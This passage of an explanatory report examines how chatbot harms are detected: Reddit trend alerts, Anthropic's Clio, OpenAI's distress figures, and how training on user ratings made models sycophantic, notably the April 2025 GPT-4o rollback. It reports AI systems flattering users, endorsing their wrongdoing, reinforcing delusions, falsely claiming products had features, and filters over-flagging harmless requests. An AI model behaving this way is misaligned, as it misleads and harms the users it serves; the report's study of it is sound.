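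The rise in posts about therapy is only a signal and doesn't prove harm. A fifth of these posts (excluding those also about companionship) described ChatGPT's positive impact, compared with 1.8% of all posts. Someone who writes that ChatGPT is more patient than a human therapist may be getting help or giving up on treatment, and we can't tell which from the post alone.

### Raising an alert as the posts arrive

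The researchers found all of this in hindsight. To find out whether anyone could have spotted the rise at the time, they replayed the posts in order through a monitoring method called PuLSE (Public and Longitudinal Signals for Evaluation). PuLSE starts with 64 features learned from the first 16 weeks of posts, then runs two kinds of test on each day's new posts.

One test checks whether the features still describe what people are posting. If the error in rebuilding new posts is clearly more than 5% above its original level, PuLSE learns a fresh set of features from all the posts so far. In the replay this happened in September 2023, April 2024 and April 2025.

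The other test monitors features the administrator has chosen. It raises an alert when there is clear evidence that a feature has become more than 5% more common than before monitoring began. Both tests use the betting method from the vaccine trial, so false alarms do not accumulate with daily checks. If the overall risk of a false alarm is set at 10%, the imaginary gambler has to reach £10 when the administrator monitors one feature, £30 for three and £640 for all 64.

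The dates of the alerts therefore depend on the feature and on how many others are under watch.

| Feature, and when PuLSE learned it | Watched alone | One of three | One of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using ChatGPT as a therapist (March 2023) | No alert | No alert | No alert |
| Medical and psychological advice (September 2023) | 19 December 2024 | 19 February 2025 | 30 May 2025 |
| Gratitude toward ChatGPT (September 2023) | 25 October 2024 | 12 November 2024 | 5 January 2025 |
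| Reliance on AI as a therapist or confidant (April 2024) | 20 October 2024 | 29 October 2024 | 17 December 2024 |

The study's main result is the alert of 29 October 2024, six months before the ChatGPT update that OpenAI had to undo. It is unclear how much credit the method deserves for that alert.

The first row of the table is the most awkward result for PuLSE. An administrator who noticed the therapist feature in March 2023 and began watching it would never have received an alert, even if they watched nothing else. Dai and colleagues think the feature was too weak or failed to capture how people later wrote about therapy. PuLSE addresses this problem by learning new features when posts change, which worked here partly by luck. It learned new features in April 2024 because posts in general had drifted, and this happened just a few weeks before GPT-4o was released. Otherwise, the administrator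 would have depended on the features from September 2023. The closest of those, watched as one of three, would have raised an alert in February 2025, only two months before the bad update.

Hindsight also helped, because the researchers picked the therapy features by hand, knowing what had happened since. They point out that a therapy feature existed from the start, so somebody could have chosen it at the time. They also reset the test whenever the administrator adds a feature, so that posts which influenced the choice are never used again as evidence. This precaution works for an administrator who has seen only the past, but the researchers knew what came later. The result in the last column is a better defence, because an administrator who watched all 64 features would not have had to guess which one mattered and would have received the alert in mid-December 2024. But plenty of harmless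 subjects grow by more than 5%, so staff would have received other alerts and had to pick this one out. The gratitude feature rose at about the same time, and the researchers doubt that anyone would have seen it as a warning.

Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, white and educated, and Dai and her co-authors call them a "highly-imperfect proxy" for everyone who uses ChatGPT. They argue that the posts are still useful when OpenAI's own data are not public. The trend did not come from a few obsessive users, since about half of each day's posts came from people who had never posted in the forum before, and only 32 users posted more than 50 times in three years. The bias in who posts matters less for spotting a change than for measuring its size, provided the mix of people posting stays roughly the same. If lonely people had started joining the forum in greater numbers, posts about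 companionship would have risen without any change in how ChatGPT affected its users.

People also post about what strikes them as new or upsetting. Posts about programming fell by two-thirds, though programmers had clearly not given up on ChatGPT. They had probably stopped finding it remarkable. Likewise, people could stop posting about a harm they had got used to, even if it continued.

### What was already known in October 2024

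An early alert is useful only if it tells people something they don't already know. An appendix to *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* reviews what the press and OpenAI had said by the time of PuLSE's alert. Given that record, the alert looks less impressive than its date alone suggests.

The *Washington Post* covered the use of chatbots for therapy on 25 October 2024, four days before the alert, and Bloomberg did so in December. Most such coverage relied on personal stories, and nobody had published figures on how common the practice was. The earliest press account of psychosis linked to ChatGPT that the researchers could find appeared in *Rolling Stone* in May 2025.

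OpenAI had raised the subject even earlier, in its August 2024 system card for GPT-4o, a document describing the model and its risks. In a section of about 300 words on "Anthropomorphization and Emotional Reliance", the company reported that testers had used language that might suggest they were forming a connection with the model. In August 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had been tracking this kind of use "for the past year or so".

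According to the paper's abstract, the alert came months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged the impact. That is fair if "the impact" means that many users were affected, but OpenAI had acknowledged the risk two months before the alert. PuLSE would have given outsiders evidence that a harm the company had anticipated was now spreading among users. OpenAI may well have had better evidence by then, but the public had no way to know whether it did.

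### Reading a million conversations without showing them to anyone

A company that wants to study its users' conversations has far too many to read, and users have often confided things in them that they would not want an employee to see. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system Anthropic uses to deal with both problems for its chatbot, Claude. The system uses a language model to read the conversations and gives human analysts only descriptions of large groups of them.

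Clio first has a model summarise each conversation with Claude in a phrase, with instructions to leave out anything private. A message naming a user's father and his hospital, for example, might become "advice on caring for an elderly relative". Clio then turns the phrases into lists of numbers, much as the Reddit researchers did with posts, groups similar ones into clusters, and discards any cluster that comes from too few accounts or conversations. A model writes a title and summary for each remaining cluster, again told to leave out private details, and another check deletes any cluster whose summary still contains them. Finally, Clio arranges the clusters into broad and narrow categories, which analysts can browse on a map or in a list.

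The researchers tested Clio's sorting on 19,476 invented conversations whose subjects they knew. It put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. In a check of 5,000 real conversations, the final clusters contained no private information. Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that the privacy protection has no mathematical guarantee. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a later paper by outside researchers, examines how to extract private information from such summaries.

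In a million conversations from Claude's free and individual paid plans, the largest category was building websites and apps, at just over 10%. Clio also found thousands of narrower uses, including dream interpretation and running games of Dungeons & Dragons. Conversations in Japanese and Chinese were more likely than others to be about caring for older people.

Anthropic also uses Clio to look for abuse. In one case, many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each request was innocent by itself, but together they exposed a network of automated accounts producing spam, and Anthropic banned the accounts. Staff also ran Clio after Claude became able to operate a computer in October 2024, because they expected to have missed some of the ways this could go wrong.

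For this work Anthropic switches off some of the privacy protections. It keeps small clusters, skips the final privacy check and lets a few authorised staff trace results back to individual accounts. A company has to identify an account before it can ban it, but these exceptions show that the privacy of such a system depends on the company's rules as much as on its design.

One use of Clio comes closer to finding unintended harm. Anthropic runs automatic filters that flag or block dangerous conversations. The researchers asked a model to score conversations from 1 to 5 for how worrying they were, then compared each cluster's average score with how often the filters had flagged it. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, and the disagreements pointed to mistakes by the filters. The filters had often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They had also often flagged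 players discussing the fighting strength of Dungeons & Dragons monsters and people who wanted help with a CV, perhaps because a CV contains personal details. A job applicant whose request was flagged or blocked would have had little reason to report it.

Apart from those mistaken flags, most of what Clio found in its safety work was misuse by users, probably because rule-breaking is visible in a conversation but the effects on a person's life usually aren't. Tamkin and colleagues list this inability to see effects outside the conversation among Clio's basic limits. Clio also can't reliably find rare events, such as a single extreme case, because it is built to detect patterns across many conversations.

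### How many users show signs of distress?

OpenAI's October 2025 post *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* contains the best-known estimates of how many chatbot users are in trouble.

| Possible sign | Share of users in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

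ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users by then, according to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, so these small percentages amount to at least 560,000 people a week with possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.2 million in each of the other two rows. Some people belong in more than one row, so the figures can't be added together. In the suicide row, the share of users includes only explicit signs, while the share of messages also includes implicit ones.

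OpenAI got these numbers by writing detailed definitions of what each problem looks like in a conversation, having outside mental health experts review the definitions, and estimating how much of its traffic matched them. Attachment, for example, counts as a concern when someone shows signs of an exclusive bond with ChatGPT at the expense of relationships, obligations or well-being.

These conversations are hard to count accurately because they are so rare. OpenAI compares the task to screening for an uncommon disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose 500 of a million users have symptoms, and the system detects 400 of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.03% of everyone else, that adds 300 people, and the company reports 700, or 0.07%. If it wrongly flags 0.06% instead, that adds 600, and the company reports 1,000, or 0.10%. The extra wrong flags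 would raise the estimate by more than 40%, even though the same number of users had symptoms.

OpenAI calls its figures initial estimates that may change materially, and warns that later measurements may not be comparable. The estimates also do not measure how much ChatGPT contributed to users' suicidal thoughts. Many people have such thoughts for reasons unrelated to a chatbot, and some of them talk to it because they are already ill.

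OpenAI's later updates focus on how the model responds. *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users and described tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) introduced "safety summaries", short notes that carry a warning sign from one conversation into the next. In internal tests on the default model at the time, safe responses improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. Neither post gave a new estimate of how many users were affected, so they don't show whether the problem had grown. The safety summaries also suggest a weakness in any count that treats conversations separately, because a person's decline may be obvious only across several of them.

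### Public posts and private records compared

| | Public posts | Company records |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | People who choose to post | Most users, though studies often leave out some groups |
| What they contain | What users say about the product | What users and the product write to each other |
| Privacy | Authors published the posts, though not for research | Users expect confidentiality |
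| Who can check a result | Anyone able to collect the posts | The company, and anyone it lets in |
| What they tend to miss | Harms people don't notice or won't discuss, and anything routine | Life outside the conversation, and whatever the definitions leave out |

Gaps in company records can hide harms. Clio's published results exclude business customers. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and academic economists, excluded users who gave their age as under 18, users who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages, anyone not logged in, deleted conversations and banned accounts. Most of these exclusions had good reasons, but teenagers may be at particular risk from emotional reliance, and people may well delete the conversations that went worst.

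Privacy is easier to protect with public posts, but it still takes care. A person who described a breakdown on Reddit did not expect to appear in a research paper. Dai and her co-authors mostly illustrated their findings with invented posts modelled on real ones. They also run a website that applies their method to new posts every day, so anyone can follow the trends and question the labels.

Outsiders can't check OpenAI's estimates of distress. The company wrote the definitions, ran the measurement and chose what to publish, at a time when the results could affect its reputation. That doesn't mean the figures are false, and a company hiding the problem would be unlikely to announce that more than a million people a week might be suicidal. But nobody else can find an honest mistake in the figures. OpenAI has since begun to publish aggregated statistics on ordinary use, called Signals, and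 its *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) draws on them. Outsiders can analyse these totals, but they can't check how a classifier sorted the underlying messages.

Users can also donate their own transcripts to researchers, which offers a middle way between public posts and usage records. Dai and colleagues cite a study by Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) of ChatGPT conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, which also found that emotional engagement grew over time. This supports the Reddit result with evidence from very different countries and from what people actually typed. But donors are volunteers, and those with the most painful conversations may be the least willing to share them.

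The two main sources work best together. Researchers can use public posts to identify possible harms and usage records to see how many people each one affects. For example, an alert in October 2024 could have prompted outsiders to ask OpenAI for the kind of figures it published a year later.

### Why a small share of use can hide a serious harm

Chatterji and colleagues sampled about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 onwards, took one message from each and had a language model classify it, so no person read the messages. Only 1.9% of messages fell under "Relationships and Personal Reflection", and 0.4% under games and role play. The researchers call the share related to companionship or social and emotional issues "fairly small". They criticise an earlier ranking, which put therapy and companionship first, for relying on forums such as Reddit. Yet on r/ChatGPT the share of posts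 about therapy had roughly quadrupled.

These findings can both be true because one is a level and the other a trend. Even the levels are not far apart, since therapy and companionship together account for only about 3.5% of the Reddit posts over the three years. Chatterji and colleagues are right that a forum is a poor guide to how people divide their time on ChatGPT, but there are several reasons not to judge harm by time spent.

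A share can stay flat while the number of people behind it rises sharply. ChatGPT handled 451 million messages a day in June 2024 and 2,627 million a year later. If personal messages stayed at 1.9% of the total, they would have risen from under 9 million a day to about 50 million. According to Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, OpenAI's Signals data show that writing lost more than a third of its share. People almost certainly ask for far more help with writing than they did in July 2024, even though its share fell.

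The share of messages on a topic also doesn't show how many people sent them. Suppose 1,000 people each send 100 messages a week, and 1.9% of the total, or 1,900 messages, are on personal matters. Those could come from 950 people who sent two each, or from 19 people who sent nothing else all week, in which case those 19 would be the ones to worry about. The two measures differ in OpenAI's own estimates, where the share of users with signs of unusual attachment is five times the share of messages. Surveys that count people give much higher figures still. A study covered by Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, found that nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for emotional support or other help with their mental health. Among users in severe psychological distress, it was almost half.

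The results also depend on how conversations are categorized. *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026) relays a *New York Times* report on a document that an OpenAI employee shared with the newspaper. The document classed about 15% of conversations as requests for life advice, nearly half of them about relationships and other interpersonal problems. That would be around 7% of conversations, several times the 1.9%, although the two figures count different things and may come from different dates. A harmful conversation may also fall outside the personal categories, since a user with a delusion about physics may look like a student.

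Some uses do far more damage per message than others. If one message in 10,000 encourages someone to stop taking essential medication, the harm is significant even though the share is negligible. People can also care more about a rare use than a common one. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, at least 30.5% of the complaints on r/ChatGPT (406 of 1,332) involved emotional engagement. Dai and her co-authors treat the gap between that figure and the smaller share of messages involving emotional engagement as some evidence of the size of the impact. The gap is better evidence of how strongly those users felt, because people can badly miss a chatbot without having been harmed by it.

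To measure the harm itself, researchers have to find out what happens to people after they close the app. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab took a step towards this with a four-week randomised trial of the psychological and social effects of chatbot use, published in March 2025 alongside OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). Such a trial can separate the effects of the product from problems people already had, but four weeks is a short time for dependence to develop.

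## When user ratings are used to train the product

In the methods described so far, people study feedback and then decide whether to change the product. AI companies also use feedback more directly, by training their models to give answers that users will rate highly.

Suppose the housing association's chatbot correctly tells a tenant that she has 14 days to clear her arrears, and she clicks thumbs-down. If staff treat the click as evidence, someone reads the conversation, sees that the answer was right and perhaps makes the wording kinder. If the association instead uses the click as a training target, nobody needs to read the conversation. The training makes the chatbot less likely to give answers like that one and more likely to give answers that tenants prefer, such as wrongly telling them they have 28 days.

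Training a chatbot on user ratings also makes the ratings less useful as evidence. A rise in thumbs-up could mean that the answers have improved, or only that the chatbot has become better at pleasing people. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

### How a rating changes a chatbot

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail how Meta trained a chatbot on "Love" reactions, the hearts that users of Meta AI can attach to an answer.

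The engineers took a million answers from real conversations and labelled each one 1 if the user had given it a heart and 0 if not. Only about one answer in 1,000 gets a heart, so they added examples with hearts until these made up 10% of the data. They then trained a language model, called a reward model, on this data to estimate the probability that an answer would get a heart. Engineers need a reward model because training the product generates far more new answers than users could rate.

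Next, the chatbot wrote four answers to the same prompt, the reward model scored them, and the training software adjusted the chatbot to make the best-scoring answer more likely. This cycle ran for about 10,000 steps. Two other reward models, based on experts' judgements of helpfulness and safety, were used in the same way with their own sets of prompts.

Meta tested three versions of its chatbot on real users, with the weight on hearts set at 0, 0.1 and 0.3. Compared with the version that ignored hearts, the 0.1 version received 9.7% more of them and the 0.3 version 28% more. Both also scored worse on helpfulness and safety, and their tone became noticeably more bubbly. When the engineers optimized too heavily for hearts, the chatbot began repeating phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!", presumably because people often give a heart as they end a conversation. The reward model also gave lower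 scores to some proper refusals, since users rarely like being refused.

Nobody has to ask for flattery to get it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user wants an opinion on a weak business plan. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the company's main measure of quality and has a 0.3 chance of a thumbs-up. A flattering answer scores 0.6 and has a 0.9 chance. If w is the weight on ratings, the total reward is

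reward = (1 − w) × quality + w × chance of a thumbs-up

| Weight on ratings (w) | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

The flattering answer scores higher overall than the frank one when w exceeds 0.25. The main measure still favours the frank answer, but its weight is then too small to decide the result.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

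Something similar seems to have happened with the ChatGPT update that OpenAI had to undo. In a short first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Sycophancy here means flattering users or agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI published a much fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats, and a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the primary reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the ratings had probably made the shift worse. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), based on interviews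 with more than 40 current and former employees, reports more bluntly that the training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Nobody outside OpenAI can retrain the model without the ratings to see whether the flattery disappears, but the company had little reason to blame its own training unless it believed that explanation.

Before the release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared prompts, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The users who received the new version liked it and, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, were also more likely to return every day. These results should not have reassured anyone, because OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn good ratings and could not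 tell from those ratings whether the model was being useful or flattering people.

Some of the expert testers who tried the model by hand said that it felt slightly off. OpenAI says they worried mainly about tone and style, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, citing three employees, report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a discussion channel about sycophancy. If so, the warning was more specific than OpenAI's account suggests. The company had no sycophancy test in its launch process, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI gave the model's good numbers more weight than the testers' unease.

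The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained at once that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday 28 April it began to restore an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

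Users therefore helped to cause the problem and then exposed it. Someone who rates an answer is usually judging a reply to their own idea, and praise for one's own idea is easy to believe. People who complained in public, however, could compare conversations, and praise means less when the chatbot gives it to everyone. The raters and the complainers may also have been different people, since an A/B test averages over ordinary users while the loudest complaints came from enthusiasts.

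The complaints solved only part of the problem. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, which Sam Altman had implied was also too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company kept it because it was better than older versions at mathematics, science and coding. Users had noticed the sudden change, but they protested much less about a milder fault they had lived with for a month. Some had even welcomed it. In March, Altman and other leaders had received emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Those emails were an early sign of trouble that a system counting only complaints would have missed.

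### What OpenAI promised and what it did

The two accounts list many promises. Evidence of what OpenAI did next comes from Hill and Valentino-DeVries and from three documents that OpenAI published within six months: *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) and the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

| Promise | Progress by November 2025 |
|---|---|
| Train models away from sycophancy | Done for GPT-5 |
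| Test for sycophancy before launch | Done for GPT-5, with published scores |
| Test for related problems | Done, with new tests for emotional reliance and for responses to signs of delusion, psychosis or mania |
| Let users choose between personalities | Done |
| Give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction | Unclear. OpenAI said it had changed how it used feedback and was improving its long-term measures, but gave no details |
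| Let behaviour problems block a launch, even when A/B results are good | Unclear. The card reports GPT-5's sycophancy scores but names no score that would have stopped the launch |
| Add an opt-in "alpha" test before some launches | Not mentioned in OpenAI's August account of its changes |
| Announce updates and explain their known limitations | Partly done. OpenAI published safety scores for an update of 3 October on 27 October |

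GPT-5 was much less sycophantic than GPT-4o by OpenAI's own measurements. On prepared prompts, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

OpenAI trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic by scoring its answers for sycophancy and using the score as a reward, so the new measure became a target as well. The commentary *GPT-5s Are Alive* objects that such training may teach a model to flatter people without their noticing. It accepts that subtle flattery is better than the obnoxious kind, but expects the approach to fail in the long run. OpenAI's figures can't show whether the model learned subtler flattery, because a scoring system that misses it during training would probably miss it in the test too.

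The October tests need similar care because OpenAI built them around cases that its existing models handled badly, which made the older model look worse than it was in everyday use. On prompts about possible delusions, psychosis or mania, the share of answers that complied with OpenAI's policies rose from 27.3% for the August model to 92.6% for the October one. On emotional reliance, it rose from 50.7% to 97.6%.

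### Why a rating in the moment misses later harm

People usually rate an answer before they have acted on it, so the rating can only reflect how good the answer seems. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the best experimental evidence that this matters.

The researchers first found that 11 AI models approved of what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. One set of questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose 2,000 posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be at fault, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

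The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of these, each person imagined being in a dispute and read one reply about it. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers randomly assigned each person a reply or chatbot that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. The table shows the effect of approval, in points on a seven-point scale.

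| | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Real dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the answer's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Intention to use the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Some participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had received disapproving replies, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval. A company that trained a chatbot on these participants' ratings would push it towards answers that make people less likely to apologise. The other person in the dispute, who may not get an apology as a result, doesn't rate the chatbot's answers.

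Telling people that an AI wrote the answer may not protect them. In the second experiment, participants trusted a reply less if they believed it came from an AI, but the reply influenced their judgement just as much.

The experiments had no neutral condition, so Cheng and colleagues cannot tell how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. They also measured people's intentions immediately afterwards, not whether any friendship suffered. Nobody established who was at fault in the real disputes, and some participants may have been right to think they had nothing to apologise for. The results are strong evidence that people prefer approving answers and are swayed by them, but much weaker evidence of lasting damage.

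Ratings from everyday use show a similar preference. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI to classify more than 500,000 conversations that Claude's users had rated, in *Who's in Charge?*. They looked for conversations in which Claude might leave users with false beliefs, make moral judgements for them, or take over personal decisions such as what to write to a partner. All three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

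The pattern changed when conversations showed signs that the harm had already happened. People who had let Claude make a decision or moral judgement for them gave ratings well below average, and many expressed regret. Some had sent a message Claude drafted and then felt it did not sound like them. But people who had apparently adopted a false belief, and did not know that anything had gone wrong, still gave better ratings than average.

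This study did not randomise the answers, so it cannot show how the same people would have rated different answers. But it suggests that ratings reveal a harm only once the user recognises it, which would make ratings least useful for detecting delusions.

Rewarding other goals can partly offset the effect of training on user ratings. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On 360 prompts designed to invite harmful deference, choosing the answers it scored highest did not much change how often such deference occurred. The other goals apparently kept the reward model from encouraging deference, but did not make it discourage deference.

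### When users ask for the old product back

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and immediately removed the older models from ChatGPT's menu. According to Surge AI, a company that evaluates AI models, some people found GPT-5 stiff and robotic and missed GPT-4o's warmth.

Dai and colleagues counted 4,898 posts on r/ChatGPT between 7 and 14 August, an average of about 700 a day compared with the usual 125. The 1,332 complaints about GPT-5 included posts about hating the new version, losing GPT-4o and losing old conversations. Of the 406 that involved emotional engagement, 164 mentioned therapy or companionship, 169 contained emotional stories about the chatbot or objections to limits on its emotional behaviour, and 73 expressed grief or a similar sense of loss.

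These people were complaining about GPT-5, which was less sycophantic by OpenAI's measure. Hill and Valentino-DeVries cite experts who agreed that it was safer, in part because it was better at detecting mental health problems. What should a company conclude when people want the riskier version back?

The posts show that many users valued GPT-4o and that its sudden removal hurt some of them, but they don't show whether the model had been good for its users. Most of the complaints had no clear emotional content. Some of these users may simply have lost a tool that suited their work. A company that treated every complaint as a symptom of dependence would misread and insult them.

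One argument for bringing GPT-4o back is autonomy. Adults choose many things that carry some risk, and most of the model's users probably came to no harm. They also know things about their own lives that OpenAI does not, such as whether they have anyone else to talk to. Removing a companion overnight can also do harm. OpenAI staff had this argument years earlier over Replika, an app that used the company's technology to create chatbot friends. Some thought the risk to vulnerable people was too great, while others thought adults should be free to decide.

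Those who favour protection can reply that the product may impair the judgement people need to make this choice. Sharma and colleagues' results support them, since users who had apparently adopted false beliefs still rated the conversations highly. Many people may be at risk. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people prone to delusional thinking, who by some estimates make up 5% to 15% of the population, are among the most vulnerable. Dependence also makes people ask for a product more insistently, so the strength of demand is a poor guide to its benefits.

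The company has a commercial interest in how this dispute is settled. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. When a change that users request would also increase revenue, the company should demand better evidence that the change is safe before making it.

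Some of the conflict may be avoidable, because a reply can be warm without approving of what the user did. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied both the tone and the content of the replies. Whether a reply endorsed people's behaviour affected whether they thought they were in the right and wanted to make amends, but a warm, human-like style had no significant effect on either. This suggests that a company could let users choose a friendly personality, as OpenAI now does, while training every personality to disagree when it should. The experiment involved only a single reply, though, and a warm manner might still encourage dependence over months. A company that withdraws a model could also spare users an abrupt loss by giving notice and keeping the model available for a limited time.

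### Remedies and the evidence for them

One remedy is to ask for ratings later, when people know how things turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS* with small language models that advised shoppers. Another language model played the shoppers and supplied the ratings. The advisers could see each product's specifications, but the shoppers had to ask about them.

The researchers scored each purchase separately from the rating. A shopper who bought something without the feature they needed scored −1, and one who bought nothing scored 0. Otherwise, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so someone who paid £500 when the cheapest suitable television cost £400 scored 0.8.

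When the researchers trained the adviser on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while the true score fell below zero. In one conversation, the adviser claimed that two televisions had the high "8K" resolution the shopper wanted, when neither did. When the shopper saw a simulated outcome of the purchase before rating the advice, satisfaction and the true score rose together. In a separate study, human participants also got better results from advisers trained this way and were more satisfied.

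Delayed ratings should work best when users soon learn whether what they were told was true, as they do when a television they ordered arrives. A company could ask a sample of users a week later whether they had followed the chatbot's advice and what had happened. This might identify people who regret sending a message on its advice. It would be less likely to reveal harm to someone who still believes a delusion, and a week is too short to judge the effect of advice to leave a marriage.

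Companies can also measure long-term outcomes, but they usually measure whether users return, which is a poor way to detect harm. OpenAI says it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. Yet the flattering update did well on return visits, and Cheng's participants were more willing to go back to a flattering adviser. Meta had chosen hearts as its training signal partly because users who gave more of them were more likely to stay. In OpenAI's month-long study with MIT, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. They may have used it more because they were already struggling, but their frequent use did not show that it was helping them.

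A better test would measure something that the company does not reward the model for, such as loneliness or time spent with friends, and compare users of the old and new versions during a randomised staged release. The drawback is that these effects may take months to appear, and OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year.

Expert judgement is faster. OpenAI promised in May 2025 to block launches over qualitative warnings "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". If that rule had applied in April, the testers' unease might have stopped the update. Testers also need the authority to say no. The privacy engineer who consulted domestic abuse centres said nobody at the company had that authority.

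The evidence for such a veto is mostly this one episode, in which the testers happened to be right. Testers may have felt uneasy about many updates that turned out to be harmless, and a veto would have delayed those too. A company could check how often testers are right by recording each tester's verdict before launch and comparing it with the problems that later emerged.

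## Who does not report, and which harms users cannot see

A company can compare its testers' verdicts with the problems that emerge after launch only if it hears about those problems. If medicines are any guide, most people who are harmed never report it, and some groups report much less than others. Some harms produce no complaints at all, because the people harmed do not use the product or cannot tell that it caused the damage.

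### How many harms go unreported

To measure under-reporting, researchers need a second count of the same harm that does not depend on voluntary reports. In *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006), Hazell and Shakir gathered 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers had obtained such a count by searching intensively for drug reactions in a group of patients. For each study, Hazell and Shakir calculated the percentage of those reactions that had never reached a reporting system.

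The median share of drug reactions that went unreported was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%. In general practice, doctors reported serious reactions more often, with a median of 80% unreported compared with 95% for all reactions. Hospital studies did not show this difference, and 95% of serious reactions went unreported. In studies of one drug and one serious reaction, the median was 85%.

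The 37 studies used very different methods, so the 94% figure is a rough estimate. Many of the unreported reactions were minor and already known, and a regulator would learn little from another report of drowsiness from a sedative.

Later work often repeats these figures instead of measuring again. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* relies on a 2006 estimate that 5% to 10% of reactions are reported, and adds that the true extent is unknown. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes Hazell and Shakir's 94% as a high figure, although it was the median. The same paper also collects newer measurements, which vary widely even for dangerous reactions. Over six years, Canadian doctors saw 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening condition in which the skin detaches, but the national programme received reports of only 4%.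 At one Australian centre, staff had filed reports for 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions. The figure was 47.5% for a group of 80 patients with severe allergic reactions.

An administrator therefore has to measure its own reporting rate rather than correct its counts with a rate from another product or country. Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues (2022) did this for two kinds of eye drops in *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs*. They compared the reactions reported per 10,000 daily doses sold with the reactions per 10,000 doses in a study that actively followed patients.

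### Why people stay silent

Reporting takes effort, and the person who reports seldom gains from it. Lopez-Gonzalez, Herdeiro and Figueiras reviewed 45 studies of health professionals in *Determinants of Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2009). Of these studies, 77% linked under-reporting to procrastination or a lack of time or interest. Other people do not know how to report. This was true of about a third of health professionals in the 13 studies that Hailu and Mohammed reviewed in *Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Ethiopia* (2020).

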